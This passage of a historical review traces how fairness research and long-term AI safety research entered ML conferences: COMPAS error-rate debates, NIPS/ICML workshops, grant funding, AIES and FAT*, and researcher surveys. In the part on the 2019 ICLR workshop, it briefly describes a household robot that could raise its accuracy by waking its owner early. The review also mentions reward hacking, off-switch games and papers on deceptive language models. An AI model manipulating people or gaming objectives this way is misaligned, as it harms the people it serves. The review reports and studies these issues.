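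The choice of definition depends partly on what happens to people with a high score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. If the label adds ten months, the law-abiding people in the example above serve an average of two extra months in the first group and half a month in the second. They have done nothing to deserve the difference, and ProPublica's measure is the relevant one for them.

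The same imbalance has different effects when a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment. A false positive then wastes a place in the program, while a false negative leaves someone without support. US federal courts used another risk score mainly for this purpose, so a difference in false negative rates would be the greater concern there.

The base rates may also be inaccurate, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighborhoods reoffend, but police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A program that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first neighborhood as riskier, although people in both reoffend at the same rate. Kristian Lum and William Isaac spoke about this kind of problem in predictive policing at the 2016 workshop. It can't be found using any of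 the three definitions, because they all rely on the recorded outcomes being correct.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that left in too many reoffenders. The correct two-year recidivism rate for all defendants was 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova's rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data and are probably too high, but her identity holds whatever the rates are.

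### Fairness in the NIPS main track

Fairness research entered the main track at NIPS in 2016 with *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. They also presented it at FAT/ML that November. The paper proposes two criteria. *Equalized odds* requires false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. *Equal opportunity* is weaker and applies only to people who deserve the favorable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whatever group they belong to.

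The method works on an existing score. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores above 600, and this cutoff admits 80% of the reliable borrowers in one group but only 60% in another. The bank could lower the second group's cutoff until 80% of its reliable borrowers pass. More people who will default would also pass, so the bank would make less money. Hardt and his coauthors considered this an advantage, because the cost of an inaccurate score then falls on the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better information about the group.

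The bank must know which group each applicant belongs to and treat the groups differently, and the law may forbid both. The call for the 2015 workshop had already listed the tension between needing sensitive information and limiting its collection as an open problem. At the 2016 NIPS symposium on law, gcr noted that ignoring such information does not solve the problem, since machine learning reproduces existing bias by default.

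In a criminal court, the people who deserve the favorable outcome are those who will not reoffend. Equal opportunity then means equal false positive rates, which is what ProPublica demanded. A program can satisfy both this and predictive parity, but in the example above it would have to miss four fifths of the reoffenders in one group.

Some unfairness does not involve a decision about anyone. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose paper was at both FAT/ML and NIPS in 2016, studied *word embeddings*, which represent each word by a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In an embedding trained on news articles, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" led to "homemaker". Part of their remedy was to find a direction *g*, of length 1, that separates words such as "he" and "she", and to remove it from words that ought to be neutral:

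*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*.

In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that this hides much of the bias instead of removing it. Words with similar stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", are still close to each other.

By December 2017 the subject was prominent on the NIPS program. Barocas and Hardt gave the *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), in which they approached fairness through statistics, causality and measurement. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had been on the closing panel of the 2016 workshop, gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias".

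Crawford distinguished *harms of allocation*, in which a system withholds a loan, a job or another opportunity from a group, from *harms of representation*, in which a system reinforces a group's low standing. Examples of the second include an image search for "CEO" that returns almost only white men and a photo program that labels Black people as gorillas. She argued that researchers had concentrated on allocation because it is immediate and easy to quantify. Harms of representation spread slowly and have no obvious error rate, but they can shape people's later decisions. She wanted computer scientists to work with people from other fields and to ask who chooses the categories a system uses. Her talk challenged much of the FAT/ML program as well as the wider audience, because equalizing error rates leaves those categories unchanged.

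### Fairness and long-term safety compared

In her report on that conference for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna wrote that near-term safety was "now mainstream", while long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She praised Crawford's keynote as a talk on neglected problems.

Both communities dealt with systems that can do well on a proxy while failing at the real aim. Arrests are a proxy for crime, and a written reward is a proxy for what a designer wants. Their methods differed because Tschantz and ProPublica could examine systems in use and count the people affected, while researchers working on shutdown or value learning had to reason about machines that did not exist, so they relied on theorems and small simulations. Long-term safety researchers also tended to write about a single person whose preferences a machine should learn, while fairness researchers started with groups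 whose interests conflict.

Fairness work and long-term safety work had different funders, with some overlap among technology companies. The Future of Life Institute funded much of the long-term safety work at these conferences. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and H2O.ai funded the first FAT* conference (FAT* 2018).

A few people were involved in both fairness and safety. Cynthia Dwork, who had coauthored an influential 2012 paper on fairness, sat on the NIPS 2015 panel on beneficial AI with Nick Bostrom. Joanna Bryson spoke at the AAAI workshop in Phoenix and coauthored a FAT/ML paper on human biases in word embeddings. Adrian Weller helped organize the reliability workshops and the law symposium, which had fairness among its themes. Wallach spoke at interpretability events that also featured Percy Liang and Krakovna. Most of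 these contacts took place at events that belonged to neither field. The FAT/ML programs for 2015 and 2016 list none of the reliability workshops' organizers and no one from MIRI.

### Criticism from both sides

Crawford made the sharpest case against long-term safety. In *The New York Times* in June 2016, she called worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that machine learning was already causing. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might well be the biggest threat. That October, she and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were drawing attention away from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to assess those systems' social effects.

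Crawford's point was that who raises a concern can affect how much money and attention it gets. This does not determine whether the concern is correct, and the charge of distraction also needs evidence that one kind of work takes resources from the other. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published the same June, did not present the two as rivals. It expressed strong support for work on fairness, privacy and security before turning to accidents.

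Advocates of long-term safety argued mainly from the stakes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people might get only one chance to control a machine more capable than themselves, because it could prevent them from correcting a mistake. A county, by contrast, can replace an unfair risk score. On this view, present harms are also more likely to be addressed, because they have victims who can complain, laws that apply and companies with reputations to protect. The COMPAS case does not weaken the point about irreversible mistakes, but it counts against the claim that present harms are more likely to be addressed. Journalists had to publish the error rates by race, and the people with the most to complain about had little power to make a court listen.

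In a 2017 paper in *AI & Society*, Seth Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their quarrel was a poor use of energy. Both sides needed AI developers to care about how their work affects society, so he proposed that they unite around that goal. His proposal would help with developers' attitudes, but a funder with only one grant would still have to choose between the two sides.

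Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe does not crowd out the public's concern about present harms. But Crawford and Calo were also concerned with the attention of researchers and policymakers, whose time and budgets are limited, and a survey of the public cannot measure that.

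Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the research literature and found that much of what its authors call AI safety deals with practical problems in current systems. They warned that equating safety with existential risk could put off researchers who have other reasons to work on it. Researchers still mostly write papers with others from their own side, as Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller reported the same year in *Mind the Gap!*

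## Organizers, sponsors and program committees

Long-term safety researchers were a small, separate group. Most of their events involved some of the same few people, although the events had different names and took place at four conferences.

| Person | Institution | Organizing role | Speaker or panelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | NIPS 2015 symposium; all three reliability workshops; NIPS 2016 law symposium; ICML 2017 interpretability workshop | NIPS 2015 (moderator) |
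| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | All three reliability workshops; Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | – |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Reliability workshops at ICML 2016 and NIPS 2016 | NIPS 2015; AAAI-16; ICML 2016 (interpretability) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | Reliability workshops at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017; Aligned Artificial Intelligence | – |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | IJCAI-16 workshop (program committee) | AAAI-16; AAAI-17 |
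| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State | Reliability workshop at ICML 2016 | NIPS 2015; AAAI-16 |
| Toby Walsh | New South Wales | AAAI-15 (editor of the papers); AAAI-16; AAAI-17 | AAAI-16; IJCAI-16; AAAI-17 |
| Francesca Rossi | Padua; IBM | IJCAI-16 workshop (program committee) | AAAI-16; IJCAI-16; AAAI-17 |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute; Cambridge Semantics | Helped set up the NIPS 2015 symposium; AAAI-16 (afternoon program) | NIPS 2015; AAAI-16 |

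The 2015 symposium, the three reliability workshops and the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop gave long-term safety a regular place at NIPS and ICML. These five events had 23 organizer positions, held by 13 people. Weller, Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell held 11 of the positions, and each event had Weller or Steinhardt as an organizer. Six of the nine people who ran the reliability workshops worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, at Stanford, Berkeley or MIRI.

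Some of this repetition is ordinary, because workshop series often keep their organizers. Been Kim, for example, helped run three of the four interpretability meetings. But the repetition means that fewer groups independently decided the subject mattered than there were events.

The organizers of the AAAI and IJCAI workshops were mainly Walsh and a group at Oxford, and included none of the 13. Mallah came closest to connecting the two sides. He was also director of advanced analytics at the software company Cambridge Semantics at the time (Tekchandani 2015: *Cambridge Semantics' Richard Mallah at NIPS 2015*). Speakers moved between the two sides more easily. Liang and Dietterich appeared in Montréal and Phoenix before they helped organize the first reliability workshop in New York, and Jessica Taylor joined them four months after her talk on quantilizers.

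### The Future of Life Institute's grants

After the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a program on global catastrophic risks, contributed $1,186,000 of the total.

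The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for Nick Bostrom's new center for research on AI policy. The others averaged about $150,000. Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer program in "applied rationality and cognition". AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, received $49,310. With another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, this would pay a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*).

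Open Philanthropy published an account of how the program worked. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisors and later the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped review the first round of applications. The reviewers found more good proposals than the planned $6 million could fund. Musk's money also had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the institute committed the full $2 million for the first year and $500,000 of it went to one-year projects, it would owe $1.5 million in each of the next two years and be unable to spend the remaining $1 million. Open Philanthropy's contribution allowed shorter projects to go ahead.

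The program's budget rules may have discouraged some applicants. The institute capped overhead, the share universities take for general costs, at 15%, and told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain the withdrawals, and might also explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This is a guess, since it had not asked the applicants who withdrew, but if it is right, the grants missed some of the researchers whose work was attracting the most attention at NIPS and ICML.

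Open Philanthropy also complained that the institute had implied there were more very strong proposals than there were. Open Philanthropy's praise for the final choices deserves some caution, because it had helped fund the chosen proposals and sent representatives to the meeting where they were selected. Its criticism is more credible, especially because the institute's staff reviewed the page before publication.

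At least five of the nine people in the table had grants: Russell, Dietterich, Liang, Rossi and Steinhardt. Dietterich was then president of AAAI and Rossi president of IJCAI, and another grantee, Manuela Veloso, was a past president of AAAI. The grants are unlikely to be the full reason safety got a place on the conference programs, because AAAI had hosted its first workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, before anyone had a grant. No record shows a society's president choosing a workshop.

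The grants more plausibly affected what researchers called safety. Dietterich's project was about systems that act cautiously in situations their designers did not anticipate, and Stefano Ermon's was about probabilistic reasoning with guarantees of accuracy. Both would have been respectable AI research under another name, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere. The program therefore increased the amount of work described as safety research more than the total amount of research.

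### Paying for the events

The Future of Life Institute filled the afternoon of the 2016 AAAI workshop in Phoenix with thirteen talks by the grantees, after Max Tegmark and Mallah introduced the history of the grants program. The panel that awarded the grants had therefore strongly influenced who would speak that afternoon before the workshop had a program.

The institute also co-sponsored the NIPS 2015 symposium. Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, mentions a plan to send the call for posters to the institute's grantees. For the 2016 IJCAI workshop, the institute paid for bursaries for people who could not otherwise have attended, and the University of Oxford says these greatly helped the day. In the call for papers for the NIPS 2016 reliability workshop, Steinhardt listed three sponsors: Open Philanthropy, CSER, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge-based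 research center. None of these announcements gives the amount of funding.

A grant for a different NIPS workshop, "Machine Learning and Computer Security", suggests the scale of funding. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as $6,771. Good Ventures, one of the organizations that created Open Philanthropy, lists it as $2,539, probably because its page predates a correction made in 2020. The average research grant from the Future of Life Institute was about 22 times the higher figure.

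Such small sums mattered because the conferences paid for little. NIPS did not cover speakers' travel and gave each workshop only four free registrations a day (NIPS (2016)). It also preferred proposals with more confirmed speakers, and a philosopher or lawyer with no other reason to attend is easier to confirm if someone pays the airfare. In 2016, ICML asked proposers whether they had secured funding. A sponsor could therefore have improved a proposal's chances as well as the event, although no record shows that sponsorship decided whether any proposal was accepted.

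### How conferences chose sessions

Long-term AI came to NIPS in 2015 through a symposium, a format the conference had just revived. Neil Lawrence, who was the last to chair the earlier symposia, in 2011, thought the conference had dropped them when it moved to Lake Tahoe because it needed space for posters. By his account, the 2015 committee brought them back because large subjects such as deep learning were in danger of dominating the conference. The new symposia were open to any subject of wide interest. Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan then proposed "Algorithms Among Us", on the social effects of machine learning, and the committee selected it as one of three.

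The audience was unusually large for a subject with few papers. Krakovna noted that almost 4,000 people attended NIPS that year but the conference accepted only about 400 papers, so most attendees had come to learn and socialize. A symposium could therefore reach researchers who would not have looked for a paper on AI safety.

Workshops faced more competition. The NIPS workshop book for 2016 lists about 50 over two days, 28 of them on December 9, the day of the reliability workshop. That summer, conference organizers turned down a proposal on hardware for machine learning even though it had a list of speakers, as its proposers announced in Nuit Blanche's *There won't be a #NIPS2016 workshop on "Mapping Machine Learning to Hardware"* (2016). The overall acceptance rate for NIPS workshops is unclear. No documented rejection of a workshop on long-term safety has come to light, but unsuccessful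 proposers had little reason to publicize a rejection.

The workshop chairs could accept a workshop without agreeing with its organizers, and they may not have considered the long-term questions. NeurIPS's abstract for the 2016 reliability workshop omits value learning, and ICML's abstract for the 2017 workshop omits value alignment and reward hacking, although both were in that year's call for papers. If the proposals were similar to these abstracts, the chairs approved the events as workshops on reliability.

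### How reviewers chose papers

Workshops reviewed papers quickly. The 2017 reliability workshop set its second submission deadline for July 17 and planned to notify authors by July 31 (ICML (2017)). Some workshops also gave prizes. At the NIPS 2016 interpretability workshop, one of the two best-paper talks was on Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's work on what different methods of explaining predictions have in common. The workshop awarded the prize without involving the main program committee. Lundberg and Lee published a fuller version of the work in the NIPS main track a year later.

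The main track was much more demanding. von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues (2016), in *The review process for NIPS 2016*, describe how it worked:

1. An *area chair*, a researcher responsible for 20 to 30 papers, assigned one senior reviewer to each paper by hand. Software added two more experienced reviewers and three volunteers from among the conference's authors.
2. Reviewers scored technical quality, originality, potential impact and clarity separately, and had to justify each score in writing.
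3. The authors replied, and the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper.
4. Area chairs made their decisions in pairs and took difficult cases to the program chairs.

Papers received about six reviews on average, and NIPS accepted 568 of 2,406, or 24%, including "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". In the published reviews of that paper, one reviewer described it as a new model in which a robot has to infer a human's reward, thought it might have practical impact, and noted that it had both theory and experiments. Another listed an undefined term and several misprints. Comments like these are about whether the model is new and sound, and a reviewer could make them without any opinion on superintelligence.

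The acceptance figures cannot show whether reviewers favored or disliked safety papers. Von Luxburg and colleagues found no systematic bias for or against any subject area, but none of their 62 areas was safety, ethics, fairness or interpretability. Researchers had to submit such papers under a heading such as reinforcement learning or robotics. The number of safety submissions is also unknown. If researchers submitted five safety papers and each had the average 24% chance of acceptance, the probability that all five would be rejected is 0.76⁵, or about 25%. With so few submissions, zero or one acceptance in a year would be weak evidence of bias in either direction.

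Rejections are even harder to trace. NIPS 2016 held an online exhibition of rejected papers, but it included only those whose authors chose to take part, so the absence of safety papers there would not show that none had been submitted.

Of the two IJCAI-17 papers on safety, the one on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues was in a special track on AI and autonomy, while "The Off-Switch Game" appears to have been in the main track. Both count as refereed publications, but a special track invites papers on its theme, so acceptance there is weaker evidence of general interest in the subject.

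### Support for the concern itself

The 2015 symposium and the refereed papers are weak evidence that AI researchers had accepted the case for worrying about very capable machines, although people sometimes cite sessions and papers this way. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued on the symposium's panels that such machines were remote. The theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" holds whether human-level AI arrives in 20 years or never, so a reviewer could accept the paper without sharing the worry.

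The open letter of January 2015 is closer to an endorsement. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk took it to mean that leading researchers considered AI safety important, and gave his $10 million in response. But the letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a researcher could sign it while thinking mainly of self-driving cars. The signatures therefore show broad support for some kind of safety research, but they are weak evidence of how many signatories expected machines to escape human control.

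## From workshops to standing conferences: AIES, FAT* and later safety workshops

In February 2018, two of the workshop series became conferences with refereed proceedings. AIES followed the AAAI workshops on AI and ethics, and FAT* grew out of FAT/ML. Researchers working on long-term safety did not start their own conference then and continued to meet mainly in workshops.

### How AIES began

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced AIES on September 20, 2017. According to ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), submissions were due on October 31, about six weeks later.

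Francesca Rossi said in an interview with ACM (2019) that the conference was started because computing conferences usually serve one discipline, and AI researchers had no conference where they could present their work to philosophers, psychologists and economists and learn from them. Both societies supported the idea immediately. She did not say who had proposed it. Rossi is a likely candidate, since she had taken part in the AAAI and IJCAI workshops, chaired the AI part of the new conference and sat on its steering committee, but this is a guess.

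The AIES call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, does not explain why the conference needed two societies and mentions only their wish to address the issues "in a scientific context". But they had a clear division of labor. AAAI handled the logistics and scheduled AIES just before its own conference in New Orleans, while ACM published the proceedings and could reach computer scientists outside AI.

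The four program chairs came from different fields. Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist, was responsible for jobs, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for law, Huw Price of Cambridge for philosophy, and Rossi for AI. The program committee is the clearest link to the workshops. The AIES program guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists 44 members, including four of the six organizers of the 2017 AAAI workshop: Toby Walsh, Paula Boddington, Judy Goldsmith and Benjamin Kuipers. Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna and Bart Selman were also members.

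Two of the six sponsors, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, were nonprofits concerned with risks to civilization. The others were IBM, DeepMind's ethics group, the accounting firm PwC and Tulane University. Rossi counted more than 250 participants. The retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018) reports that registration sold out, with over 300 people registered.

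### The first AIES program

AIES accepted 61 of 162 submissions, or 38%, according to figures listed with the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. NIPS accepted 24% of submissions in 2016.

The organizers invited work on long-term safety by including "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" among the twelve topics in the call, as reproduced in PhilEvents' *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. But judging by the titles in AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018), only one technical paper was clearly about long-term safety, Ryan Carey's on the robot with a sign error. Three more covered related policy questions: the rhetoric of an AI race, AI strategy, and how to regulate for accidents. Long-term papers therefore made up 2% of the total, or 7% if those three count. Eleven papers were about bias or fairness.

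The share had been about a third at the first AAAI workshop in 2015, so it fell when a conference replaced the workshop series. AIES may have received few such papers, though it did not publish a list of rejections. A machine learning researcher with a strong theorem had reason to send it to NIPS or ICML instead, where it would reach more colleagues.

Carey spoke in a session on value alignment. The session's other three papers were about choosing norms that fit moral values, combining preferences with ethical principles, and robots that learn social norms for moving among people. At AIES, "value alignment" covered much of what earlier authors had called machine ethics. Each session had four ten-minute talks followed by a 20-minute panel with the speakers, so authors from different traditions had to discuss their work together.

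In one of the machine ethics papers, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned about the consequence engine that Louise Dennis had helped to verify. They showed that a small change to a robot with such an engine could make it competitive or aggressive, because the robot can use the engine's predictions to harm a person as easily as to protect them. A proof that the original engine selects good actions would not apply to the altered one.

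AIES gave alignment more room in its second year. AIES's program guide, *The Second AAAI / ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019), lists an invited talk by Anca Dragan on specifying a robot's objective as a problem that people and the robot solve together. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield presented a paper on incomplete contracts, the subject of her talk at the 2017 NIPS workshop. With McKane Andrus, they also studied "silly rules", which bring no direct benefit. Such rules can still help a newcomer, human or machine, learn with little at stake whether a group enforces its rules, because people who enforce a dress code probably enforce the important rules too. Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation joined the sponsors that year.

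### FAT* compared with AIES

FAT* met at New York University's law school three weeks after the first AIES. Solon Barocas, who had started FAT/ML with Moritz Hardt, was general chair. The conference also drew on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and data transparency, according to ACM FAccT.

| | AIES 2018 | FAT* 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | AI, law, philosophy and economics, with a chair for each | Computer science, statistics, social sciences, humanities and law |
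| Program committee | 44 members | 46 members |
| Accepted papers | 61 of 162 | 17 (the announcement gives no submission total) |
| Attendance | More than 250 or more than 300 | More than 450 expected |
| Main subjects | Machine ethics, value alignment, governance, bias, jobs | Fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems |

The FAT* call for papers described a review process designed for several disciplines. Authors submitted anonymous papers of eight to ten pages and chose one or more of six topics, which determined who would review the paper. They could also ask for only an abstract to appear in the proceedings, which mattered to legal scholars because publishing the full paper there might have prevented them from publishing it in a law journal. Reviewers did not know whether an author had chosen this option. The conference also accepted longer versions of workshop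 papers, so authors could expand their work from FAT/ML and submit it for full review.

The papers in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) are about present-day systems, not long-term safety. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta, whose experiment on job advertisements O'Neil had heard about in Montréal, wrote with three coauthors about who might be legally responsible for discrimination in online advertising. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

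Some researchers took part in both conferences. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini presented the follow-up study at AIES in 2019, where it won the prize for best student paper. They found that the companies named in the first study had since reduced their errors. Barocas was on that year's AIES program committee. FAT* became affiliated with ACM in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT immediately after its 2020 conference.

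### Safe ML at ICLR, 2019

In May 2019 Krakovna, who had reported on several of the earlier events, co-organized Safe Machine Learning at ICLR, a conference on deep learning, with the aim of bringing near-term and long-term researchers together. As described by Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, the organizers divided safety into three areas:

- *Specification* is defining what the system is for. It includes reward hacking, side effects, learning preferences and fairness.
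- *Robustness* is designing the system to withstand disturbances. It includes adaptation, verification and safe exploration.
- *Assurance* is monitoring and controlling the system while it runs. It includes interpretability, privacy and interruptibility.

Most of the subjects covered in separate workshops from 2015 to 2017 fit into this scheme. The speakers also came from those workshops. Hadfield-Menell spoke on specification, Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial examples, and David Krueger, a co-organizer of the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, presented a paper on distributional shift.

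Krueger and his coauthors studied systems that cause the shift themselves. In their example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. If the owner wants coffee on half of all mornings, a robot with no other information is right half the time. But if the owner wants coffee on 95% of mornings after being woken early, the robot can raise its accuracy to 95%, without getting better at prediction, by waking the owner early and always predicting "yes". The paper demonstrated this kind of incentive in experiments and described a way to avoid it.

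Other papers took up problems that the earlier work had left open. Carey tested quantilizers on versions of three standard tasks in which the observed reward differed from the true one. The quantilizer earned more true reward than either an agent that imitated people or an ordinary reinforcement learner. Vanessa Kosoy addressed irreversible damage, which the theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa had excluded. Her algorithm learns to avoid traps if it can leave some decisions to an outside adviser.

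About 100 people attended. Of the 35 accepted papers, only five were on long-term safety, while 14 were on adversarial examples, which had accounted for half of the near-term submissions. The panelists agreed that interpretability was useful for every safety problem, but one warning was that solutions to near-term problems may not be general enough to help with value alignment.

### Workshops at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS

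Two other workshop series began in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI in Honolulu in January and AISafety at IJCAI in Macao in August. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of CSER, which had sponsored the 2016 reliability workshop, helped organize both. Richard Mallah, who had arranged the afternoon program in Phoenix, also helped organize AISafety. By bringing in safety engineers, whose profession certifies aircraft, trains and cars, both workshops continued the interest in verification that Dennis had brought to Austin.

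Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt helped organize the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022. Its main topics were the four headings in the 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Krueger helped organize a 2023 workshop on socially responsible language models, which covered both fairness and safety.

### Tracks and conferences in 2025 and 2026

AAAI made the largest change to a main conference. It ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and another on AI alignment in 2025, which had its own issue of the proceedings. Walsh was one of the three editors of that year's proceedings (AAAI (2025)). The alignment track's 66 papers include "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", which Russell co-wrote. Another, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, concerns what inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine about people who discount the future inconsistently, the kind of person Evans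 and colleagues had modeled ten years earlier.

Hadfield-Menell was one of three chairs of AAAI's 2026 alignment track. The call for papers covers scalable oversight, interpretability, governance and the control of systems that may surpass human intelligence, and it lists corrigibility among its keywords. The organizers wanted work on these questions to have the same standing as research on making AI more capable.

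The track published at least 97 papers, nearly 50% more than in 2025. But AAAI (2026) reports that reviewers considered roughly 23,000 main-track papers, almost twice the previous year's number, so alignment's share of the conference may not have grown. AAAI gives no separate submission total for the track.

The count also depends on a broad meaning of "alignment". The track's AAAI table of contents lists papers on deceptive language models and on confirmation bias in people who oversee AI, but also one on color perception in vision models and one on how well language models write Chinese essays.

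AIES and FAccT both continue. Virginia Dignum and S. Matthew Liao, two of the five conference and program chairs of AIES 2026, were on the conference's first program committee (AIES (2026)). The 2026 FAccT meeting was in Montréal, where FAT/ML began. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Russell, holds a newer conference that covers both near-term and long-term questions. It first met in Paris in February 2025 and met again a year later. The 2026 submission totals for these three meetings have not yet been established.

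### Separate conferences or the main program?

A separate conference can provide reviewers who know the subject. NIPS had no subject area for ethics in 2016, and a paper on legal liability would have had no obvious reviewers there. AIES held two sessions on law and two on philosophy. These disciplines clearly gained, because the main tracks had published little of their work for a new conference to draw away.

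A separate conference, however, mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. A planning researcher at AAAI could walk into an ethics workshop between other sessions, but had to decide in advance to attend AIES. AIES also had only about 300 places, so it could not reach as many people as a NIPS symposium.

Fairness research offers some evidence on whether a new conference draws researchers away from existing ones. Five months after the first FAT*, FAT/ML held its fifth workshop in Stockholm, the same week ICML met there. Fairness researchers evidently did not abandon the machine learning conferences. However, fairness had already been the subject of a NIPS tutorial and keynote, and a less established subject might have fared worse.

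Both arguments are weaker than they look for long-term safety. AIES published so few technical papers on the subject that it can hardly have drawn many away from NIPS or ICML, or provided a secure place to have them reviewed. AAAI's alignment track is a compromise, with its own review criteria inside a main conference. Authors must choose between it and the main track when they submit, and AAAI does not transfer papers between them. A paper accepted to the alignment track has therefore satisfied reviewers asked to judge its relevance to alignment, but it has not had to compete with the rest of AI, as a main-track paper on the same subject has.

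## Evidence on whether long-term safety gained a foothold

A research subject has a foothold in a field if it would survive the loss of the people who brought it there. One sign is a recurring venue, which long-term safety had, as Safe Machine Learning and AAAI's alignment track show. The other signs are researchers' opinions, refereed papers, authors new to the subject, and citations from outside the founding group, the circle at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley that wrote most of the early papers. Opinions are the weakest of these because giving one takes no effort, while a newcomer's paper takes months of work and has to satisfy reviewers.

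### Researchers' opinions in 2016

The best evidence on opinion is a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017). Her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at NIPS and ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Those groups were not a sample of conference authors, so their answers are a poor baseline for the workshops.

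Grace's survey is a better baseline. It ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016, and the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop met on June 23, so most of the answers came in before ICML or NIPS had hosted one of these workshops, though after the 2015 NIPS symposium.

The survey included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous, followed by three questions.

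| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point to an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Much less 22%, less 41%, equally 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, equally hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |

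Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems. Andrew Ng reportedly said something similar in Montréal, that someone should do this research but not him. People who held both views might well accept a good safety paper as reviewers, but few would write one.

Another question was how much society should prioritize "AI safety research". About 47% answered "more" or "much more", 41% "about the same" and 11% less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the definition, which covers any AI research aimed mainly at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities. The examples include interpretability, formal verification and policy research as well as long-term existential risks. A researcher who wanted only more readable medical programs could have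 answered "much more", so the questions about Russell's argument are better evidence on long-term safety.

### The later surveys

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Conferences and journals sampled | Respondents | Want safety research prioritized more |
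|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 47% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 70% |
| 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 72% |

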